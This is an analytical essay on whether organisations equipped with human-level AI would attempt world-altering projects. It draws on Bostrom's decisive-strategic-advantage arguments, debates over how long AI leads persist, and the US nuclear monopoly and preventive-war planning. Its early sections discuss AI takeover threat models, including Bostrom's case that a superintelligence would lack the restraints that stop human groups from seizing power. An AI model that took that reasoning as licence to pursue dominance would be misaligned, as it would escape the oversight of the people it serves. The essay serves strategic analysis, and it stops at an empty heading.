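# How organisations' norms and appetite for risky projects might change after human-level AI, and whether powerful new organisations would form

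## The question, and what holds organisations back today

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Less has been written about the organisations that would own it than about what goals it might have and whether anyone could control it. Those organisations would include companies, armies and governments, and perhaps some that don't exist yet. Large organisations today rarely attempt extreme projects, meaning projects whose success or failure would change who holds power or endanger very many people. For example, car makers do not plan coups, and banks do not stake all their capital on one technology that might kill their customers. Whether organisations would still avoid such projects if they had human-level AI depends on why they avoid them now. There are several reasons, and AI would probably weaken some of them much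 faster than others.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom posed the question in its most extreme form. If one project to build advanced AI pulled so far ahead of the others that it could take over the world, would it do so? He calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to permit complete world domination. The term applies whether or not the holder ever uses the advantage. The United States may have had something like it, or been close to it, in the few years when it alone had nuclear weapons, and it did not conquer the world.

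A holder of a decisive strategic advantage who used it fully would create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can block any threat to its own supremacy and control such things as taxation and the division of territory. It could be a global dictatorship or a democratic world republic, but also a friendly superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everybody enforces on everybody else. All of these could solve the world's major coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, so using a decisive strategic advantage would not necessarily be wrong. For states, a singleton would be unprecedented. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the change as a move from anarchy to hierarchy in international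 relations.

### Why a human group might leave the advantage unused

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his view that people who held such a lead would be less likely to use it to build a singleton than a superintelligent machine would be in the same position. He reaches this conclusion by considering each factor that inhibits people and asking whether it would also inhibit a machine.

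For individuals and governments, most resources bring diminishing returns. A person will typically refuse to wager all her capital on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and a state will typically refuse to risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, so someone who valued each further dollar or acre as much as the last would accept either one at slightly better odds. Most people would want far better odds, but Bostrom argues that an AI might value each further unit of resources as much as the last.

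People also often decide by rules that do not maximise anything. Some are averse to risk as such. Some "satisfice", which means they stop looking once they find an outcome that is good enough. Some hold to side-constraints, which are prohibitions that apply however attractive the consequences of breaking them. Bostrom observes that human decision makers also often seem to be acting out an identity or a social role. For example, a general who thinks of himself as a servant of the constitution may never consider whether a coup would succeed.

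Uncertainty about the outcome also holds organisations back. Revolutions that overthrow the old order often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, and this tends to deter anyone considering an irreversible, unprecedented act that breaks norms. A superintelligence might understand its situation more clearly and hesitate less.

For a study of organisations, his most interesting reason is that conspirators fear each other. If a hundred people could seize power, sixty of them could do it together and shut out the other forty. But then thirty-five of the sixty could shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Nobody can be sure of being in the last coalition, so each of the original hundred has good reason to uphold the existing rules. A single unified machine would not have this reason, because it would have no members to shut out.

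The last restraint is the harm that conquest would cause. Conquering the world by nuclear war would have caused almost unthinkable harm, even if only one country had the bomb. Enough technological superiority would reduce that harm. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to lay down arms voluntarily. He adds that if the aim were a fair and representative world government, it is not clear that there would be a cogent moral objection.

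Bostrom mostly argues that the restraints on people need not apply to an AI, which shows that an unrestrained machine is possible but leaves open how likely it is. He also compares a human group without superintelligence to a superintelligence without a human group, while the organisations of interest here fall in between, with people still giving the orders and human-level AI doing much of the work. Only some of his reasons apply to these organisations. Elsewhere in the chapter he remarks that the parts of an AI system, unlike human workers, need not have preferences of their own, so the system would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. A company that replaced most of its staff with such systems would avoid some internal trouble, but its directors would still have the ordinary human aversion to losing everything.

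### The restraints in one list

Here, a restraint is anything that keeps an organisation from an extreme project it could attempt. Bostrom's reasons and some of his remarks about governments reduce to seven restraints.

- Poor odds: the project would probably fail, or nobody can tell whether it would succeed. Uncertainty about how revolutions turn out belongs here.
- Aversion to risk: the people in charge have a good deal already, and would mind losing it more than they would enjoy an equal gain.
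- Lack of ambition: they have no use for the prize. A firm that wants a steady profit has no plans for the world.
- Norms, the shared expectations inside an organisation about what it does and does not do. Side-constraints and social roles work in this way.
- Law: regulators can break up a monopolist, and a state can tax or expropriate it. Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they think is close to an explosive gain in capability.
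- Staff who refuse, leak, resign or plot against their leaders. Economists treat this as one kind of principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting those who act for you to do what you want.
- Rivals who retaliate, or who strike first because they see what is coming.

Risk aversion, lack of ambition and norms are internal to an organisation, while its odds of success, the law and its rivals are mostly external. A new technology can change the external factors without changing the organisation's attitudes. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell why an organisation holds back. If a company has never had any prospect of seizing a country, the fact that it hasn't tried is weak evidence that it has scruples about doing so. The informative cases are those in which the odds improved, or the law no longer stood in the way, and an organisation then had to decide whether to act.

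A small calculation shows how the restraints combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real organisation. Let *p* be the chance that a takeover succeeds, and let U stand for how much the organisation values an outcome. A purely calculating organisation attempts the takeover if

*p* · U(win) + (1 − *p*) · U(lose) > U(now),

which is to say, if *p* exceeds [U(now) − U(lose)] / [U(win) − U(lose)].

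| Organisation | U(win) | U(lose) | U(now) | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented with what it has | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Contented, and expecting harsh retaliation if it fails | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 95% |
| Afraid that a rival will soon overtake it | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Values gains in proportion to their size; winning is worth 100 times the present | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| The same, but failure is as bad as victory is good | 100 | −100 | 1 | 50.5% |

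The difference between 90% and 1% comes entirely from how the organisation values the prize, which illustrates Bostrom's point about diminishing returns. A change of leaders or owners could therefore matter as much as a change of technology. The fourth kind of organisation has no taste for moderation, but it becomes far more cautious once failure carries a severe enough penalty, so rivals and courts can still hold it back. The third case is perhaps the most worrying, because leaders can reach it without any change of temperament, simply by coming to think that present conditions will not last.

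The formula leaves out norms. An organisation that treats a norm as a side-constraint never compares the formula's two sides, so better odds don't change its decision while the constraint holds.

### Whether anyone would get that far ahead

All of this would matter much less if no organisation could get into a position to take over. Bostrom argues that the size of the leading project's lead depends mainly on the speed of "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. At speeds in between, a modest lead can grow. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which the AI takes nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do, and three more to reach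 superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start would then finish three months before its follower reached the nine-month point. Such a head start need not be unusual, since Bostrom puts the lag in six strategic technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union at between one and 60 months.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He wrote that new technologies typically spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, so larger groups overtake it. The small group usually won't try to keep its technology to itself, because a technology is useful in proportion to the scale of its deployment, and the group can earn more by selling or leasing it. Sharing is more dangerous in wartime, but Christiano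 expected coalitions to form and pool their technology even then, until at most a handful of factions remained. Anyone who predicts a decisive strategic advantage from AI therefore has to explain why AI is an unusual technology. The explanation he considered, taken from Bostrom, is an abrupt jump in productivity. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase to outcompete the rest of the world, and he thought a jump that large was conceivable but unlikely.

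The commenter diegocaleiro objected that a project need not match the world economy if it can match the world's armies, or steal. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought it much more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would rob the world without serious repercussions. In the terms of the list, he is relying on law and on rivals. He conceded that very fast changes, especially ones that took the world by surprise, could produce a decisive advantage. His figure also depends on the size of the team. By the same arithmetic, an organisation that spent a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold increase, which is much easier to imagine.

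Grace's own notes contain a different objection. AI might come to outperform the rest of humanity put together without anyone gaining a strategic advantage, because the AI may not be one strategic unit. Different parties across society may control different copies, each adapted to its owner's ends, and she calls this the usual outcome for technological developments. In some sense the developer's AI would have taken over the world, but the systems would be acting on behalf of much of society. Her point moves attention from what the technology can do to who commands it. (Whether thousands of copies of one mind would in fact stay loyal to thousands of separate owners is a further matter.)

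In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's premise that the future would look like the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread over many projects. He still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more. He argued that in the industrial era, a thirty-year lead would have been enough to take over the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, for example, and Germany as it stood in 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of about 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the lead required shrinks to somewhere between three years and about four months, and technology projects quite often have leads of that length. To keep its lead, a project would hoard its own discoveries while using everyone else's published ones, and live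 for a few years on investors' or government money. Leaks and spying would not be enough for competitors to catch up, because they would continue at roughly the present human pace while research accelerated.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of this. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) explains that he had confused a lead counted in hoarded ideas with a lead counted in time. If the leader holds 90 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains access to 30 new ones a year, the lead is three years. If progress everywhere speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 300 a year, and the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months. The leader could keep its three years only by hoarding ten times as many ideas, which is implausible if most of the ideas it uses come from public research that helps the rival equally. Kokotajlo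 compares this to two cars with a strong wind behind both, where the distance between them grows a little but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. He now thinks that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo still believed that a short lead would be enough and that short leads are common, but he no longer expected a project to keep its lead. He sees two ways around this problem. The first is for a single corporation to do, say, 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Public research would then matter less, and he thinks that share would probably be enough. The second is for a project to take control of something larger. Christiano had by then agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but he still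 doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones, and that he was imagining a corporation taking over the American government without a war, through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery". Another commenter on Grace's post had already cited Cortés and Pizarro as examples of small groups bringing down empires.

More recent authors divide along much the same line. RAND, the American policy research organisation, suggests that early leads in general AI could erode as rivals invest and imitate, or that a leader could entrench itself permanently, and observes that the debate often rests on competing intuitions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in the case for a decisive advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that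 AI leads erode faster than talk of an arms race assumes, partly because computation for AI keeps getting more efficient. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that very advanced AI may give no decisive advantage over competitors who are only slightly behind, and that states facing subjection could steal the leader's models, sabotage its work or bomb it. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the leader would also have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could accept, which requires meeting several demanding technical conditions. On balance, the argument that leads erode looks like the stronger one for an ordinary company among close competitors, but it looks much weaker for a state or a state-backed company.

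Several of these restraints would do little to stop a country from becoming dominant through economic growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a country that leads in AI and grows faster than the others, and faster each year, until it produces nearly all of the world's output. It would gain a decisive strategic advantage without aggression and without breaking any international norm. The analysis leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. Forethought concludes that the leader could do this only if it tried hard to. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay disputes that condition, arguing that technology leaks at a human pace however fast the leader grows. If Forethought is right, such a country would be held back largely by a lack of ambition, apart from its rivals.

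These arguments also mostly take ambition and norms as given. They cover what an organisation with certain wants would do with new powers, but seldom whether its wants would change or whether organisations with other wants would displace it. The research group AI Impacts came closer to these questions at a workshop in January 2015 on "multipolar" futures, in which power stays with many parties. Grace (2015), in *Multipolar research questions*, announced the resulting list of research projects that February. One entry in AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* is how far the values prevalent when AI arrives would shape the long run if everyone must compete. Another is which other features of the starting point, such as social institutions, would have lasting effects. A third is whether a team that creates brain emulations, minds copied from human brains into software, years before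 anyone else would gain extreme influence, and whether it would keep it. The participants also wanted to know which innovations might reduce principal-agent problems. Reducing them would make an ordinary firm more efficient, but it would also weaken one of the seven restraints, the staff who refuse.

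## The atomic bomb: a dangerous project, an unused monopoly and new institutions

The United States built the atomic bomb in about three years, was the only country that had it for the next four, and never used it against its main rival. Early on, some of the scientists had wondered whether the first explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. The case is relevant to both the risks an organisation will take to get a powerful technology and what it does with the power afterwards.

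In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) recommends the bomb as a reference case for technologies such as AI. People knew from the start how much the bomb would matter, and all five major powers tried to build one during the Second World War, so historians can compare their attempts. Ord also warns that these were national programmes in a total war, while companies may do more of the work on newer technologies.

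### Whether the bomb could set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer met at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that an atomic explosion would produce temperatures never before reached on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei in the air might then fuse, releasing energy that might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too. Hydrogen in sea water might do the same. If so, a single test could burn the planet. Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

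Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the fullest version of the calculation, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out in a classified report. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated layer of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The three physicists therefore looked at the ratio

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production.

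A fire could keep itself going only if this ratio fell below 1.

They deliberately overestimated the rate of energy production. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and break up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus (an alpha particle), releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). They assumed that every reaction releases this maximum and that fast nuclei fuse whenever they collide, although later measurements gave a lower probability. The hot nuclei also lose energy to electrons, which radiate it away as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the heated region loses that energy permanently.

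The safety factor falls as the temperature rises. The lowest value the three found was about 1.6, at just over 10 MeV (more than a hundred billion degrees). A bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, and at that temperature nitrogen nuclei seldom have enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion. A ball of air roughly 57 metres in radius would also have to reach the higher temperature, because alpha particles would escape from a smaller ball before passing on their energy.

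The physics is reassuring, but some of the work behind it came after the first test, code-named Trinity, in 1945. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote their report in 1946. Before Trinity the project relied on earlier calculations, including estimates by Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in Wiescher and Langanke's view the scientists could not yet call ignition impossible. Physicists at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the early 1950s, and for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data mattered. Even the 1946 report ends with a call for further work, because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

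It is uncertain how much risk the project's leaders were willing to accept. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton would have let the work proceed only if the chance of vaporising the world was below three in a million. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, doubts the story. Many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and Ball wonders how much of her interview with Compton really took place. Bethe denied that there had ever been a threshold, saying that ignition was impossible. If Compton used the number, it was stricter than most safety limits but not negligible. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting later generations.

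Ord gives the team credit for checking, since other groups might have dismissed the worry, but he criticises the conditions in which they checked. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb, which made them prone to motivated thinking. He also doubts that a handful of people in one country had any right to decide for everyone else that the checking was thorough enough. He cites the 1954 Castle Bravo test as evidence that such experts can be badly wrong. Los Alamos scientists expected a yield of 5 megatons and got three times as much, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing.

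The comparison with Bravo is imperfect because the scientists were trying to predict Bravo's yield accurately, whereas the ignition calculation set an upper limit by exaggerating the danger at each step. An upper limit can still hold despite errors in the quantities it includes, but it doesn't protect against an overlooked reaction, which was the error at Bravo. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the ignition report omitted one reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. That reaction could not have ignited anything, but bomb tests had doubled the share of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s. Ord suggests that a "red team" could have made the strongest case against proceeding, and that a second group could have analysed the problem independently. The project could have done both and stayed secret.

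### How fear of a German bomb affected the decision

Compton and Oppenheimer believed that German scientists were working on a bomb, so they concluded that they had to press ahead while estimating the risk. Bethe thought the hydrogen bomb "a terrible thing", but he worked on it because he assumed that the Germans would have had the same idea.

This argument is incomplete as a reason for running the risk of ignition. If a test could burn the atmosphere, a German test could burn it too, and an American test would only add a second chance of disaster. Hurrying made sense only if winning would stop the Germans from testing, or if defeat by Germany was bad enough to justify the extra risk. Compton rejected the second justification in his remark about slavery, at least where the risk of extinction was large.

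The Germans were not close to a bomb. Their physicists doubted that they could build one in time to affect the war, and Germany put its money into the V-2 rocket instead. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could continue without limit, and got no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler disliked that possibility but joked that scientists might some day set the globe on fire, adding that he would not live to see it. The Americans were hurrying to beat a rival that was largely imaginary by then, and they kept hurrying after Germany surrendered in May 1945, carrying out the Trinity test in July. Ord notes that the timetable was also meant to produce the bomb before the war ended by other means.

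Some of the same scientists had been more cautious before the war. In March 1939 Teller, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi met to discuss whether to publish papers on the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish, but he accepted the majority's decision not to. Ord praises this as a remedy for the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic of several parties decides for all of them because any one can act alone. But the decision bound only those at the meeting. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team refused Szilard's request for silence and published in *Nature* that March and April. A secret German project followed within days of the second article.

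### The monopoly and the case for preventive war

The American monopoly lasted until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Declassified government figures show that the American stockpile was tiny for most of that time.

| Year | American bombs | Main war plan or study |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | The Joint Chiefs of Staff approve a report on the bomb as a strategic weapon |
| 1946 | 9 | Pincher: bomb Soviet industry at once, blockade the country and mobilise to invade it |
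| 1947 | 13 | Broiler: a similar air attack, with fewer forces available |
| 1948 | 50 | Crankshaft: a similar air attack, with a list of industrial and command targets |
| 1949 | 170 | Harmon Report: the probable effect of bombing 70 Soviet cities |
| 1950 | 299 | NSC-68: a general review of American strategy |

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that military planners assumed any war with the Soviet Union would be total. They saw the bomb as a very powerful way to destroy factories, refineries and transport, as bombers had done in Germany and Japan. Some hoped that a quick atomic offensive would make an invasion unnecessary, but they did not count on it. The Harmon Report estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but have little effect on the public's will to fight, and might even strengthen it. Meanwhile, Soviet forces could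 easily overrun large parts of Western Europe.

These estimates bear on Bostrom's suggestion that the United States may have been close to a decisive strategic advantage. In the comments on Grace's post, JoshuaFox thought that the country could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and rapidly building more bombs. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would probably have led it to seize the rest of Europe. The Harmon Report supports Lumifer. Until at least 1949 the United States could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union, but its own officers did not believe that it could win quickly. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, no small group within it could easily have done so.

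Some people nevertheless wanted to attack while the advantage lasted. This would have been a preventive war, one begun to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. The strategist Colin Gray distinguishes preventive war sharply from pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is about to attack, and says that only preventive war is controversial. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, lists Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who expressed the reasoning behind preventive war during the monopoly.

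Preventive war had more support inside the American government than the official record suggests. Gentile quotes a classified memo in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. Ofstie sat on the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. In December 1947 that board recommended that the country revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider this. They sent him the report with the relevant paragraphs in brackets and told him the decision was political. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, attached a letter describing the proposal as a duty to order atomic "retaliation" against an attack that had not yet happened.

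Officials who argued for preventive war in public did less well. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, said in Boston that the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech, though he kept his post until the following year. Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, relieved him of his post. Anderson had been teaching officers a version of the same doctrine since 1947, so his superiors seem to have objected less to the idea than to his saying so in public.

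Both men spoke after the monopoly had ended and war had broken out in Korea. The political scientist George Quester wrote a book about the monopoly years, when an attack would have been safer and the public heard less about the idea. Truman later wrote that many in the military had wanted preventive war, and that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile accepts that preventive war never became official policy, but thinks Truman projected a later idea, deterrence, back onto a period when planners mainly thought about how to win.

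The government's fullest written answer came in 1950, in a paper known as NSC-68. *NSC-68*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*, traces the paper to January 31 of that year, when Truman asked for a review of American aims in light of the Soviet bomb. Its drafters considered existing policy, isolation, war and a rapid military build-up, and recommended the build-up. They rejected preventive war because an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet leaders surrender, and Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. They also thought a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, even if they rallied behind the war once it began. But the drafters left room for pre-emption, since they wanted the country, if possible, to be able to strike before a Soviet blow landed.

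### Why the United States did not attack

Historians still disagree about which reasons mattered most. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain important American choices about nuclear weapons. The rival explanations lead to different predictions about how an organisation would act if it had a much larger advantage, such as far better AI than everyone else.

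The years after the American nuclear monopoly offer a partial test of whether the United States had held back because it had too few bombs. If that was the reason, a country with enough bombs would have attacked, and so would a holder of a true decisive strategic advantage. By 1953 the American stockpile had passed a thousand, far more than the Soviet Union had. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that many officials saw this lead as a "wasting asset" that would lose value as the Soviet arsenal grew, and that interest in preventive war continued well into the Eisenhower administration. Yet the United States did not attack, and Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in 1954. The test is only partial because the Soviet Union was also building more bombs, and by then an attack might have led to the destruction of several American or allied cities.

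Soviet ground forces could instead have been the main obstacle to using the monopoly. They threatened Western Europe, and no number of bombs on Soviet factories would have stopped them quickly. This explanation also predicts that restraint would disappear with a large enough advantage. An organisation that could disable an opponent's armies as well as its industry would not face such a threat. Bostrom's imaginary country that can disarm everyone at the press of a button is in this position.

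Domestic opinion would be a more durable restraint, because it does not depend on the enemy's strength. Gentile reports that leaders were often cryptic when they advocated preventive war, since it offended a powerful American ideal of never striking first. But public opinion restrains leaders only while they need the public as voters, taxpayers and soldiers. The war plans of the 1940s involved mobilising the whole country. The public would have much less say over a project that a few people could carry out secretly and cheaply. Public opinion is also an uncertain restraint once a war has started. NSC-68 predicted that Americans would probably support the war.

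The remaining explanation is moral. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls the norm against using nuclear weapons the nuclear taboo. It cannot explain much about the first years of the monopoly, because the United States had just used two bombs on cities and planned to use many more in a future war. In her account, the norm developed gradually and already had some influence during the Korean War. Korea is helpful evidence because the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Korea or China, though neither had any. *Containing the Atom*, a paper in a student journal, goes further, arguing that American policy-makers deliberately built a tradition of non-use between 1945 and 1950. That is hard to reconcile with the war plans of those years, which began with atomic bombing.

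Such a norm could restrain even an all-powerful organisation if its members still believed in it. But the taboo applies to one type of weapon, and a country that gained its advantage through AI might never need that weapon. The older norm against striking first would carry over more easily because it concerns the act of attacking, but it too was under pressure in the 1940s. Anderson wrote that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. By that definition, almost any attack on a rival's arsenal would be self-defence. The Bikini board wanted to redefine aggression in a similar way. Both would have kept the norm's wording but changed what counted as the first blow, and norms may be more likely to fail this way than through outright rejection.

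The United States may also not have wanted world dominance enough to take the risk. Larks, another commenter on Grace's post, applied Bostrom's point about risk aversion to the monopoly and thought the country would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of world dominance and destruction. In 1945 it was already the richest and most secure great power, so it resembled the contented organisation that attacks only when success is nearly certain. Success was far from certain, according to the Harmon Report.

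All of these restraints operated at once, and NSC-68 gave both practical and moral reasons for restraint, so we don't know which would have been enough alone. The monopoly shows that a government can hold a dangerous advantage without using it when an attack would bring heavy losses and an uncertain outcome. It is weak evidence about what the same government would have done if victory had been easy.

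### The organisations that the bomb created

The bomb also changed which organisations mattered, starting with the one that built it. President Roosevelt gave his support in 1939, but for most of the next three years a badly run committee with little money was in charge of the work. Its head, Lyman Briggs, received a British report with crucial results on how to make a bomb and filed it away without showing it to the American scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. In 1942 the government set up the Manhattan Project under the Army. Ord calculates that the country spent about $1.8 billion on the bomb in the last three years, compared with $15 million in the three years before. A new organisation with a single purpose built the bomb in about three years, after an existing office of the same state had done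 little with the technology.

More new bodies followed after the war.

| Organisation | Began | Who created it | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Air Command | 1946 | US Army Air Forces | The bombers |
| RAND | 1946; independent from 1948 | Air Force and Douglas Aircraft | Nothing directly; it supplied research |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Act passed in 1946; at work from 1947 | US Congress | Nuclear materials, factories and, at first, the bombs |
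| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1957 | Member states | Inspections of civilian nuclear material |

Strategic Air Command went from weakness to great influence in about five years. In a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, not one bomber crew completed its mission as planned. By the early 1950s the command was central to American military power. It was part of the Air Force, which had separated from the Army only in 1947. Several of the advocates of preventive war whom Gentile discusses were airmen who believed that no defence could stop bombers and that the only protection was to destroy them on the ground. An organisation built around a new weapon had developed its own ideas about when to use it. But preventive war also had supporters in the Navy, including Ofstie and Matthews.

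The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, controlled the bombs, so a general who wanted to start a war on his own would first have had to get the weapons from civilians. When the military asked for custody in 1948, Truman refused. The commission was less able to limit what the country built. In 1949 its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled them within months. As Nautilus recounts, the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, after a hearing at which his reluctance over the hydrogen bomb counted against him. Experts who opposed a project could lose their careers in government without stopping it.

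RAND, a nonprofit, is the only one of the four that was neither a government agency nor a treaty body, though it began as an Air Force contract with an aircraft company and was funded mainly by the government. Its influence came through its analysis. In the early 1950s, its researchers showed how vulnerable overseas bomber bases were to surprise attack, and Strategic Air Command changed how it used them. Nobody founded a private company that owned atomic bombs. The law would not have allowed it, because the 1946 act gave the government ownership of the material used to make them. The cost would also have stopped most companies, since the Manhattan Project employed about one American in a thousand at its peak. Companies have built today's most capable AI models without comparable legal barriers, so the bomb is a poor guide to whether powerful new organisations would be public or private.

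Attempts to create a powerful international body failed. During the war the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, hoping to avoid an arms race, proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb and making them partners. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill blocked the plan. Ord thinks the plan would have had little downside, since Soviet spies had already obtained the secrets it would have shared.

The American government made a larger offer in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would license and inspect other atomic activities, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. It would have come close to Bostrom's singleton for this one technology. The United States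 promised to give up its bombs, but only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and would not surrender its veto. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Security Council never adopted it.

The two countries disagreed mainly about what should happen first. The Americans would not disarm before they could inspect the Soviet Union, and the Soviets would not open their country to inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb. Any leader in AI that offered to share control would face the same problem, because its rivals would have to trust it while its lead was greatest.

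The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, has a much smaller task. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It owns no bombs, and it can punish violations only by withdrawing its own assistance and reporting them to the United Nations. Three countries already had nuclear weapons when it opened, and most of the others had no general duty to accept its inspections until the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after Trinity.

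## Bombing, submarines and poison gas: which norms survived the Second World War

The American nuclear monopoly is hard to learn from because so many restraints operated at once, but the war that preceded it allows a closer comparison. In 1939 the main powers professed to accept three limits on warfare: submarines would not sink merchant ships without first ensuring the safety of those aboard, aircraft would not bomb civilians, and armies would not use poison gas. The limit on submarines had largely collapsed in the Atlantic within two months and the limit on bombing within about a year, but the limit on gas largely held between the major powers in Europe until the war ended. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, points out that all of this happened in one war, so differences in the stakes cannot explain the different outcomes.

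### The three limits in 1939

The submarine rules were the most precise. A surface warship can stop a merchant ship, search it and take the crew aboard before sinking it. A submarine has little room for prisoners, and aircraft and other ships can attack it while it waits on the surface, so its safest tactic is to fire without warning. The naval powers drafted rules against this at Washington in 1922, accepted them as international law at London in 1930 and reaffirmed them in the London Protocol of 1936, which Germany joined. The rules barred a submarine from sinking a merchant or passenger ship until the people aboard were safe, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and with land or another ship nearby.

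No such treaty covered bombing. A commission of jurists drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1922 and 1923, but governments never ratified them. On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the countries at war to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, on condition that their enemies did the same. The promise left unclear whether they could bomb the many factories and railway yards in cities.

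The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let countries make and store it. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so in practice the ban was a promise not to use it first. The United States and Japan had signed the Protocol without ratifying it. The British government was worried enough about gas that it had already handed out tens of millions of masks.

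### How two limits broke and one held

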